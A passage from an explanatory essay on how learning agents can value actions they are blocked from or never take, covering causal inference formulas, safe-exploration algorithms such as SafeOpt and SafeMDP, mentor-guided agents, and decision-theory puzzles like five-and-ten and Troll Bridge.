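An action that an agent is blocked from taking may still happen in another way. The wind might open a door that the agent isn't allowed to open, or patients might choose a treatment that their doctor isn't allowed to prescribe. These cases are useful evidence about the action's result, but whatever made the action happen may also have affected that result.

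Causal inference distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where x happened, from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x happen. The usual framework is a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some unobserved factors. Making x happen means replacing x's function with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged.

*Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) uses the example of diet, cholesterol and heart failure. Suppose half of a population follows a diet, and a family history of heart disease makes people more likely both to follow it and to develop heart failure. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

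| | Have low cholesterol | Stay healthy with low cholesterol | Stay healthy with high cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diet | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Not on the diet | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Of the people on the diet, 46% stay healthy (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%), compared with 66% of the others (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60%). The diet looks harmful in this comparison, which mixes the effects of diet and family history.

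If the records don't include family history, the "front-door" formula can still separate the two:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Here x is the diet, z is the cholesterol level and y is staying healthy. The formula requires that the diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and that no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and either the diet or the heart.

The inner sum gives the effect of cholesterol by averaging over people on and off the diet. With low cholesterol, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65% would stay healthy, and with high cholesterol, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45% would. The outer sum weights these figures by how often each cholesterol level follows from the diet:

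- If everyone followed the diet, 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61% would stay healthy.
- If nobody did, 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 45% = 51% would.

So the diet helps, and a doctor who isn't allowed to prescribe it can learn this from people who chose it themselves.

Now suppose the diet is illegal and nobody follows it. In the records, 65% of people with low cholesterol and 45% of people with high cholesterol still stay healthy. With everyone off the diet, family history no longer affects who has low cholesterol. But the records don't include P(z | x), the probability of each cholesterol level on the diet. If a share q of people would have low cholesterol on the diet, (45 + 20q)% would stay healthy. That could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so we can't tell from the records whether the diet would beat the current 51%.

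If a laboratory study established that q = 0.8, the answer would again be 61%. The formula therefore needs either natural occurrences of the action or a known mechanism that supplies the missing probability. As a safeguard, Lee and Bareinboim's program doesn't use a formula until every value the formula requires has appeared in the data.

The hall has the same structure. The caretaker's visits show the value of being in the room, as the inner sum does for cholesterol, but not where the door leads, which corresponds to P(z | x).

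### Actions that nobody can carry out

The diet example also includes an action that nobody can take, which is to set a person's cholesterol directly. The inner sum shows that setting it low would keep 65% of people healthy, so an action's value can be identifiable even if no agent will ever perform it. This assumes that low cholesterol occurs naturally both on and off the diet, and that an imposed low level would have the same effect as a natural one.

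Lee and Bareinboim mainly ask which of the remaining actions are worth trying in bandits, one-step decision problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. If the agent could set cholesterol directly, it would never need to try the diet, because the best cholesterol level would always be at least as good as the best diet. When the agent can't set cholesterol, the diet becomes a candidate, and in the example it is the best one, at 61% compared with 56% if the agent leaves people alone. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that cholesterol still responds to the diet, and the agent can't interrupt that pathway by intervening on cholesterol directly.

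Lee and Bareinboim also use causal formulas to learn about one permitted action from the results of another. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this sped up learning, reducing regret by 35% and 39% for two standard bandit algorithms in a problem with the same structure as the diet example. Every action was available to the agent, so these simulations don't measure how well the formulas work when an action is blocked. Lee and Bareinboim prove that any formula their program finds is correct, but not that it finds every formula, so a value may be identifiable even when the program finds no formula for it.

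Sometimes an agent can't control the action of interest but can experiment with something related to it. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a condition on the causal diagram for when experiments on one set of variables determine the effect of intervening on another, and an algorithm that calculates the effect whenever this is possible.

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a practical version, in which researchers want to know how knowledge of a retirement plan affects people. They can't assign knowledge at random, but they can offer randomly chosen people money to learn about the plan. Suppose the offer raises the share of informed people by 30 percentage points and the share who enrol by 6. If the offer affects enrolment only through knowledge, and knowledge has the same effect on everyone, then knowledge raises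 enrolment by 6/0.3 = 20 percentage points.

The offer has to lead at least some people to learn about the plan, or the calculation would be 0/0. Similarly, ringing a bell could help the robot learn about the door if the ringing sometimes led the caretaker to open it and let the robot through. If ringing never got the door opened, the robot would learn only what happens when it rings the bell.

### Predicting an effect and revisiting a particular case

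Predicting what would happen if the robot opened the door is different from answering the counterfactual question of what would have happened if it had opened the door yesterday. The counterfactual question is about a particular past case, so the answer has to take account of everything already known about that case.

Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may have no effect, or half of the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A randomized trial can't distinguish these two cases, however many patients take part. But they differ in what would have happened to a patient who took the drug and recovered. Without the drug, this patient would still have recovered in the first case but not in the second.

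Even an agent that can try every action may be unable to answer counterfactual questions. It doesn't need to answer them to learn action values, because these are averages over what would happen from a given state. Korkmaz calls the values of unchosen actions "counterfactual", but they are predictions of these averages. Nothing in the hall is random, so the counterfactual and predictive questions have the same answer there.

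Yang and Gerstenberg used both kinds of question in an experiment in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences* (2025). Participants planned routes across a grid of 24 tiles, trying to avoid quicksand. Safe tiles were always sand, and unsafe tiles had an 80% chance of being quicksand each day. If an unsafe tile turned out to be sand today, someone imagining a different route on the same day should treat it as sand, but someone imagining a new day should expect an 80% chance of quicksand there.

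In the first study, 60 people completed 15 trips on each of four grids. After each trip, one group planned a route for an imagined new day, another planned a better route for the day just passed, and a third did neither. Nobody received feedback on the imagined routes. The group that replanned the day just passed didn't navigate measurably better on later trips than either other group.

A second study with 98 people also tested their knowledge of the grid directly. Those who had imagined alternative routes classified an estimated 0.24 more tiles correctly than those who hadn't, with a 95% credible interval from 1.01 fewer to 1.48 more. This rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Participants seem to have taken the exercise seriously, since their imagined routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than their actual routes.

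Imagining a route reveals nothing new about the tiles, so an ideal learner wouldn't have gained any knowledge from it either. The robot in the hall benefits from calculation because it has separately learned the room's value and where the door leads, and still has to combine them. In the quicksand task, planning was easy once people knew which tiles to avoid. Yang and Gerstenberg suggest this as one explanation. They also suggest that the exercise may have taken too much mental effort, or that people in the comparison group were already imagining alternatives unprompted. They warn that simulation may do more harm than good when a person's model of the environment is inaccurate.

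People seem to learn from imagined outcomes in some tasks. *Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2025) reports initial results from 69 people, who gave the most weight to alternatives that had large outcomes or were better than what they had chosen. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the imagined outcomes are accurate, but otherwise favouring the best-looking ones could lead to overestimates, much as the maximum in the Q-learning update does for actions missing from the data.

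## How much can exploration be restricted before learning fails?

Engineers forbid many actions provisionally, because nobody knows yet whether they are safe, and would allow the ones shown to be safe. Interruption schedules handle this by letting each action through now and then. The methods in this section mostly require evidence that an action is safe before allowing it, so they may never allow some actions.

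### Moving outward from safe actions

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy score for it. The agent must never pick an action whose true score is below a limit h. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where some untested patterns could hurt the patient.

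The agent starts with at least one action that its designers know to be safe, and it assumes that similar actions have similar scores. If the score f changes by at most L per unit of distance d, the agent can declare an untried action x safe when

f(x′) − L × d(x′, x) ≥ h

for some action x′ whose score it knows. Suppose the limit is 0, L is 2 and a tried action scores 1. An action at distance 0.5 can't score less than 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the agent may try anything within 0.5. If the action at that distance turns out to score 0.8, the agent can go another 0.4 further. Noise makes the steps shorter. If the agent knows the first score only to within 0.2, it has to treat it as 0.8 and can go only 0.4.

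The algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each action a predicted score and a margin of error. It uses the predicted score minus this margin in place of f(x′). Among the actions it has declared safe, it considers those that might score highest and those that might show further actions to be safe, and it tries the one whose score is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and finds an action almost as good as the best it can safely reach.

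The best action overall may be much better than any the agent can reach. Suppose the actions lie along a line, with the same limit and the same L. The starting action, at position 0, scores 1. The score falls to 0 at position 1 and to −0.5 at position 1.5, then climbs to 4.5 at position 4. The agent can go to 0.5, where the score is 0.5, then to 0.75, then to 0.875. It keeps getting closer to position 1 but never passes it, so it never tries the action that scores 4.5. It can only work out that this action's score lies between −6 and 6, and more trials before position 1 won't narrow that range.

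A good action can be out of reach even if no unsafe action lies in between. Suppose the only two actions are at positions 0 and 0.6, with scores of 1 and 2. The agent will never try the second action because, given what it knows, that action's score could be as low as −0.2.

Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm with the same information could certify an action outside the reachable set as safe. As with the two halls, the agent's data fit both a world where the action is good and one where it is unsafe. To go further, the agent would have to accept some risk or get information from another source.

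The agent also assumes that L is correct. If scores can actually change by 3 per unit, an action at distance 0.5 might score −0.5, and the agent would discover this by trying it. A more cautious L of 4 would halve the first step to 0.25 and leave more of the good actions out of reach.

### Safe to enter and safe to leave

SafeOpt can pick any action it has classified as safe at any time, but a robot has to travel to a place to test it and may not be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a state only if the state's safety score is above the limit according to the smoothness rule, the agent can reach it from states already classified as safe, and the agent can return to those states without passing through an unsafe one.

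In the original hall, the third condition rules out the door whether the room gives a reward of 3 or nothing, because the robot can't leave the room in either case. This is stricter than avoiding traps. A trap is a state from which the agent can't recover the rewards it could have had, and the room that gives 3 isn't one. SafeMDP also assumes that nothing is random and that the agent already knows where every action leads, with only the safety scores unknown.

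Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover didn't know the heights in advance. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to be careful. The area included a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't get out of. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

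Removing parts of the algorithm showed what each one did. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck where it had no safe way forward. Without the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A version that didn't favour places likely to expand the safe area stayed safe but explored much less.

This is a good demonstration, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The researchers had to tune the statistical model to get both safety and useful exploration, and they used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. They chose those margins for safety at each iteration, not over the whole run.

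### Pruning with an adviser's estimates

An adviser who already has a rough idea of what each action is worth can use it, instead of smoothness, to decide which actions to allow. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses such estimates to decide which actions to block, an approach called action pruning.

Let Q_H(s, a) be the adviser's estimate of an action's value if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The estimate is never wrong by more than β. The program allows an action only if

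Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

where the maximum runs over all the actions in that state. The best action always passes. Its estimate is at most β too low and any other estimate is at most β too high, so it can't trail the highest estimate by more than 2β. An action that passes is at most 4β worse than the best one, because the estimates may differ by 2β and the errors may hide another 2β.

Suppose the room gives a reward of 3. Opening the door is worth 27, and working for one step before opening it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. Let β be 0.5, and suppose the adviser estimates these values as 26.5 and 25.8. The estimates differ by 0.7, which is less than 2β, so the robot is still allowed to work. Working once lowers its return by 1.7, which is within the guaranteed limit of 4β = 2.

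But a robot that works on every step never opens the door, so it earns 10 instead of 27, a loss of 17. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof only limits the loss from a single action. Losses from repeated mistakes can add up to as much as 4β/(1 − γ), which is 20 here. The other half of the result, that the rule never removes the best action, still holds.

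The adviser needs to know a great deal already. An adviser whose estimate of the door's value is within 0.5 already knows which room is behind it. An adviser who knows only that the door is worth either 0 or 27 can't guarantee an error below 13.5. The program would then allow every action whose estimate is within 27 of the highest, so it would block nothing.

The program rejects any attempt at a pruned action and adds a penalty, so the agent learns nothing about the action itself and can't tell whether a person or the environment stopped it. Abel and colleagues tried this in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning performed almost as well as one with it, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. In this experiment, a program that already had the speed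 limit blocked the actions. A human adviser might have to watch until the agent had attempted each catastrophic action once, after which the program could use a stored list to block those actions.

### Restrictions that depend on the route

Pruning permanently removes an action from a state, whereas Chen's rule against turning right twice in a row blocks the action only when the agent reaches that state by certain routes.

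Chen proves that such a restriction preserves optimality if and only if, for every action in every state other than the goal, some permitted route lets the agent reach the state and take the action. "Optimality" here means that the agent can still visit every state-action pair, as Q-learning requires.

Suppose a robot starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner, and may not move right twice in a row. After moving right into the second square of the top row, it can't move right again. But it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then it may move right. Every other square also passes the test, so the robot can learn all the values. If the rule instead allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down, the top row fails the test, because no downward move ends there and the robot can never move right from it.

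A restriction that fails the test may still allow an optimal route. If every move carries the same penalty, going down, right, down, right, down and right is one of the shortest routes to the goal, and the second rule allows it. The robot could find this route without learning the value of moving right in the top row.

The reverse can happen under the first rule. The robot learns values for the unrestricted grid, so the policy that looks best may include two moves to the right in a row. If the restriction stays in force after training, the supervisor will have to keep blocking that policy.

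The supervisor can enforce a rule without knowing the environment, but Chen's method can check in advance whether the rule preserves optimality only if the environment is known and has no randomness.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

An agent could instead never give up on any action. This is harmless if the agent can get from any state to any other, because it can then recover from every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes this property, which is called ergodicity. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

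The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. What happens next may depend on the entire history, and the environment never restarts. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected return converges with probability 1 to the best possible return from its current position. This standard is modest because it compares the agent only with what is still achievable from that position. A robot stuck in the worthless room meets it, because no policy could do better there.

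An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering a recognizable kind of situation in which following some fixed policy for a set number of steps would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. Otherwise, Cohen and colleagues say it becomes inaccessible. They also make a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's prospects in the real environment never approach permanent maximum reward.

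Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that the word suits an advanced agent in the real world, where even ordinary objects can be dangerous, but not a chess program.

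The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the agent follows some policy ten times and never again. A second environment could behave identically until the eleventh attempt and then give maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, it keeps passing up the best possible return, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

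The argument about the two halls used the same technique, but here an agent must open the door to do well in both environments.

To complete the proof, suppose the agent keeps trying a policy that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it on each attempt. The agent's chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0.

A weaker standard requires only that the agent's shortfall shrink on average over time. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for this standard when opportunities for destruction recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

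The theorem gives no time limit, so it doesn't show that curious agents die quickly. It also assumes that the agent must perform well in every computable environment, including strange ones where the eleventh attempt leads to endless reward. A designer who can rule out such environments in advance can build an agent that stops trying. In theory, permanently blocking every action that could destroy the agent would also protect it, because its destruction would be inaccessible and the theorem would hold without any harm to the agent.

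Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world. They give an example of an agent that is not asymptotically optimal and chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one quarter to the second action giving 1 from the beginning and one half to it always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first.

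Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now at least 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent is better off not trying again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour. An agent that must be certain of finding such a reward has to keep taking the same risk forever.

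### Letting a mentor take the risk

Someone else could take the risky steps instead of the agent. Pruning requires a person who can recognize a dangerous action before the agent takes it, and Cohen and colleagues think pruning is the better solution where it works. But people avoid many complicated and unfamiliar sequences of actions without knowing that they are dangerous. They can't warn the agent about these sequences, but they may still be safe to imitate.

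Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers falls to 0, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and with traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better than all three and better than its mentor, and it asked the mentor for help on about 7% of steps.

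Mentee learns what happens when it acts as the mentor does, so it gets no evidence about the room if the mentor never opens the door. Only its exploration is safe. When it isn't asking for help, it maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs, so it would open the door itself if it gave each room a probability of one half.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more careful agent. The agent ranks possible models of the environment by their probability given its experience and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a set share of its total belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across those models.

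In the hall, an agent that gave each room a probability of one half would keep both models. Opening the door pays 0 in the worst case, so the agent would work instead. It would open the door on its own only if the probability that the room pays 3 rose above 95%, while a robot that maximizes its expected return would open it once that probability reached about 37%.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent needs a mentor too. At each step, it draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that environment. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. Suppose it draws a model in which the room pays 3 and a mentor who opens doors. The agent may then ask for help, and if the mentor works instead, the agent becomes less confident that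 the mentor opens doors. If the mentor keeps working, the agent eventually stops asking without learning what the room pays.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking falls to 0. They also prove a safety result for events up to a complexity limit, which the designer chooses and builds the set of models to cover. For any such event, a high enough share makes it very likely that the agent will never cause it unless the mentor already has. The designer doesn't need to know how to describe the event, which is useful because nobody can list every possible disaster.

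The agent can avoid an event without knowing that it is bad. The theorem applies equally to good events that have never happened, so a very pessimistic agent may leave an excellent action untried unless the mentor takes it, much as SafeOpt can leave an isolated action untried.

The results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the models the agent considers. The mentor doesn't have to be competent, but the agent has no protection from the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor opens the door to the worthless room, the robot is stuck there. Cohen and Hutter accept that nobody could run the agent in its general form, but hope practical approximations will keep some of its properties.

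*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires more of the adviser and gets a stronger guarantee. The agent uses a variant of posterior sampling, which draws a model from the agent's beliefs and acts on it, and an added routine hands some decisions to the adviser. Kosoy proves a limit on the agent's regret without dividing experience into episodes or assuming that there are no traps. Regret compares what the agent earns with what it could have earned from the beginning, so an agent that falls into a trap can't have low regret. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

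According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the adviser take it there. The guarantee requires that the adviser always have some chance of choosing the best action, and Cohen and Hutter add that the true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses.

Under the assumption about the adviser, an agent can learn even from a refusal. Suppose a robot knows that its adviser never opens the door to a worthless room, but opens the door to a room that pays 3 at least 5% of the time when asked. If the room pays 3, the chance that the adviser responds to 100 requests by working instead of opening the door is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. After 100 refusals, a robot that initially considered the two kinds of room equally likely would be more than 99% sure that the room is worthless.

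The robot can learn the door's value without anyone opening it, because the adviser's choice depends on what is in the room. But the robot can reach the wrong conclusion if its assumption about the adviser is wrong. If the adviser never opens unfamiliar doors, the robot will become just as sure that the room is worthless when the reward inside is actually 3.

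## What is the value of an action the agent is certain not to take?

An agent may be certain that it won't take an action even when nobody is stopping it. The robot in the hall might follow its own rule against opening doors, or it might have read its own program and concluded that it will choose to work. Decision theorists have asked what "the value of opening the door" means in such cases, because one common definition of value doesn't assign a value to an action the agent is certain not to take.

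### Dividing by zero

That definition takes the value of an action to be the expected utility given that the agent takes it, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is:

E[U | a] = Σ u × P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

The sum runs over the possible utilities u, and A is the action the agent takes. Suppose each room is behind the door with probability one half, and the robot opens the door with probability 0.01 whichever room is there. The probability that it opens the door and gets 27 is 0.005. Dividing by 0.01 gives one half, so opening the door is worth 13.5. If the robot is certain to work instead of opening the door, both probabilities are 0 and the formula gives 0/0.

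Letting the probability of opening the door shrink towards 0 doesn't give the door a single value, because the limit depends on why the robot would open it. If the robot opened the door only after a tip that the room's reward is 3, and such tips were right 90% of the time, the door would be worth 24.3 however rare the tips were.

A causal model avoids the division because it treats the effect of each action as known separately. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why this separation is hard to get. Such an agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, and the agent may know itself well enough to predict that choice.

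Another way out is to start from conditional probabilities instead of calculating them by division. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use a conditional probability system, which has a separate probability distribution for every possible piece of evidence, including evidence the agent considers impossible. The distributions must satisfy two conditions:

μ(F | F) = 1

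μ(H | F) = μ(H | G) × μ(G | F), where H is a special case of G and G is a special case of F

Let F be everything that could happen, let G be the robot opening the door, and let H be the robot opening the door and finding a room that gives a reward of 3. If the robot is certain to work, the second condition becomes 0 = μ(H | G) × 0, which holds for any value of μ(H | G). The robot could set it to 0, 0.5 or 1 and value the door at 0, 13.5 or 27 respectively. The system guarantees that μ(H | G) has a value, but someone has to choose it.

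Halpern and colleagues use these systems for beliefs about how the world works, not for an agent's beliefs about its own actions. They read the extra distributions as a description of how the agent would react to a surprise, which the agent need not anticipate.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also reach a definite and wrong conclusion about an option it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* works through, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

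If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

We would expect it to take the 10, but if it searches for long enough it takes the 5. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can prove S as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
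2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this by going through the first three steps itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

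S is true as a statement of logic because the agent never takes the 10. But the agent uses S to predict what would happen if it took the 10, and that prediction is false. The agent would discover the error by taking the 10, but S is its reason not to. Thinking for longer wouldn't reveal the error either, because the proof of S contains no mistake.

The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. Suppose it instead searched for any such statement, shortest proofs first, and took the option with the higher proven value. It would take the 10, because it is easy to prove that it gets 5 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10. But in a world that is harder to predict, this straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious proof stays almost as short, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

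People don't seem to have this trouble. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online chapter on the same problem, Demski suggests that someone who knows she will take the $10 may also have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does her no harm because she takes the $10 anyway, whereas the agent in the example has its absurd idea about the better option.

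If the agent is slightly uncertain about which action it will take, it no longer divides by zero, but the value it calculates can still be wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The expected utility it calculates for going right is therefore that of a damaged agent going right. The agent may avoid a good path because it associates the path with being broken.

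### Taking every action now and then

A stronger proposal is to make the agent actually take every action with some small probability. *Troll Bridge*, a post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, connects this to three similar rules:

- If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action a probability of 0, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
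- Take each action at random with probability ε.

The first two are versions of the "chicken rule". In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with this rule and consistent logic can't prove that it will leave the 10, because such a proof would make it take the 10. That stops the spurious argument at the third step. The rules with ε also give the agent experience of every action, so it can base its estimates on data.

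*Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could learn that taking the 10 yields 10 on exploratory steps and still believe that it yields 0 on all other steps.

Garrabrant points out that an agent in the real world cannot be reset, so exploration will sometimes lead it to do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. A commenter had proposed making ε infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number, so that the formula would no longer divide by zero and the agent would never really take the action.

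Garrabrant compares this to giving the agent private random bits and promising that they affect nothing except its action. In his view, that promise already gives the agent a causal account of what its action changes. Like a conditional probability system, the infinitesimal therefore defines a value for the door without giving the robot any evidence about the room.

### Is exploration a hack?

*An environment for studying counterfactuals*, another online post, describes a test for agents that have to evaluate actions they may not take. The agent predicts the utility of every available action. The program usually carries out the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability it picks one at random. A good agent earns a high utility and accurately predicts the utility of the action the program carries out, but its predictions for the other actions are not checked.

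However, the agent first sees an observation, which may reveal whether the program is about to explore. Suppose the program explores 10% of the time, choosing equally between the door and working, and the robot otherwise works. Before the observation, the probability of choosing the door is 5%, so its conditional value is well defined. If the observation reveals that this is an ordinary step, the probability falls to 0, and computing the conditional value again requires dividing by zero. The robot could ignore the observation, but it would also lose any other information the observation contains.

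In the discussion below the post, one participant called exploration a hack and argued that a good decision theory shouldn't need the agent to take occasional random actions. On this view, the agent has a natural source of uncertainty because it hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any of its options.

Another participant asked why, in that case, almost all multi-armed bandit algorithms explore. Without exploration, an unlucky early result could make such an algorithm permanently abandon the best action.

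The reply was that a bandit problem has many rounds, so what the agent learns early is useful later. A one-shot problem has no later rounds, so exploration serves only to make the values well defined. One commenter agreed that exploration is a hack but considered this separate from how to evaluate untaken actions, and was content to rely on exploration for now.

The distinction between repeated and one-shot problems seems sound. If an agent faces the five-and-ten problem once and takes the 5 with probability 0.01 to explore, it loses 5 cents on average and learns nothing it can use. But an agent's natural uncertainty while it is still thinking has the same limitation as the infinitesimal ε. The bandit objection is right that the robot would still need a trial or one of the substitutes for it.

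Scoring predictions only on the actions taken leaves the same gap. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, by Benson-Tilsen, describes a scheme in which a market of simple programs, called traders, predicts what would follow from each possible action. The traders earn rewards for their predictions about the action the agent took, so a trader with a perfect record could predict anything about an action the agent never takes. Benson-Tilsen says the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it only as a baseline.

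### When exploration gives the wrong answer

Even a real trial can mislead, because an action may have different results when taken unpredictably than when taken routinely. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if he could get away with it. The interviewer might fail to predict a theft that came from rare random exploration, or might see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The trial would then make stealing look profitable, even though an applicant with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

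Sometimes an agent decides to try an action but never gets the chance. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, someone is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Suppose the problem repeats, the driver is never wrong, and the hitchhiker loses 100 if he pays and 1,000, rather than his life, if he is left behind. An agent that has been paying decides to try refusing the next time it is in town. The driver predicts this and leaves it in the desert. The agent still plans to refuse, so she leaves it behind again in the next round. After ten rounds, the agent has lost 10,000 instead of the 1,000 it would have lost by paying, and it has never been in town to try refusing.

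The agent can avoid being left behind every round by tying exploration to the round number instead of to its next visit to town. If it plans to refuse in every tenth round, the driver leaves it behind only in those rounds. But it pays whenever it reaches town, so it still has no record of a refusal there. It may notice that it never explores in town. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence could infer from this that the driver is predicting it, but one that models itself as separate from its environment can't infer this directly.

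An action can also yield less reward when the agent takes it to explore. In a version of the Troll Bridge problem in *Musings on Exploration*, a troll blows up a bridge whenever an agent crosses it as an exploratory step. Staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing as the bridge blows up is worth 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that starts with a low estimate for crossing will cross only when it explores, so it gets 0 every time it crosses and never learns that a deliberate crossing is safe.

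If the same agent starts with a high estimate, it crosses deliberately and gets a payoff of 1 each time. If it explores on 10% of steps and crosses on half of those, 90 out of every 95 crossings are deliberate. The average payoff from crossing is about 0.95, so the agent keeps crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats this dependence on starting beliefs as unfortunate but reasonable, since an agent that gets hurt on every attempt should stop trying.

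In the original Troll Bridge, starting beliefs make no difference. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. The agent reasons about its own program and follows the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would prefer to stay. Only the chicken rule could then make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, and it stays. It would stay even if being blown up lost it only a millionth of a point.

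According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that learns from experience and explores might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds this proof. So the rule that protects an agent from one spurious proof also makes it vulnerable to another.

A commenter thought the agent was reasoning sanely, because it could cross only by proving its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. The reply was that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before asking whether she would have to be insane to play it. *Musings on Exploration* says the problem isn't a good argument against exploration in particular, since a version of it plausibly affects almost any agent.

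### Policies that a learner can settle on

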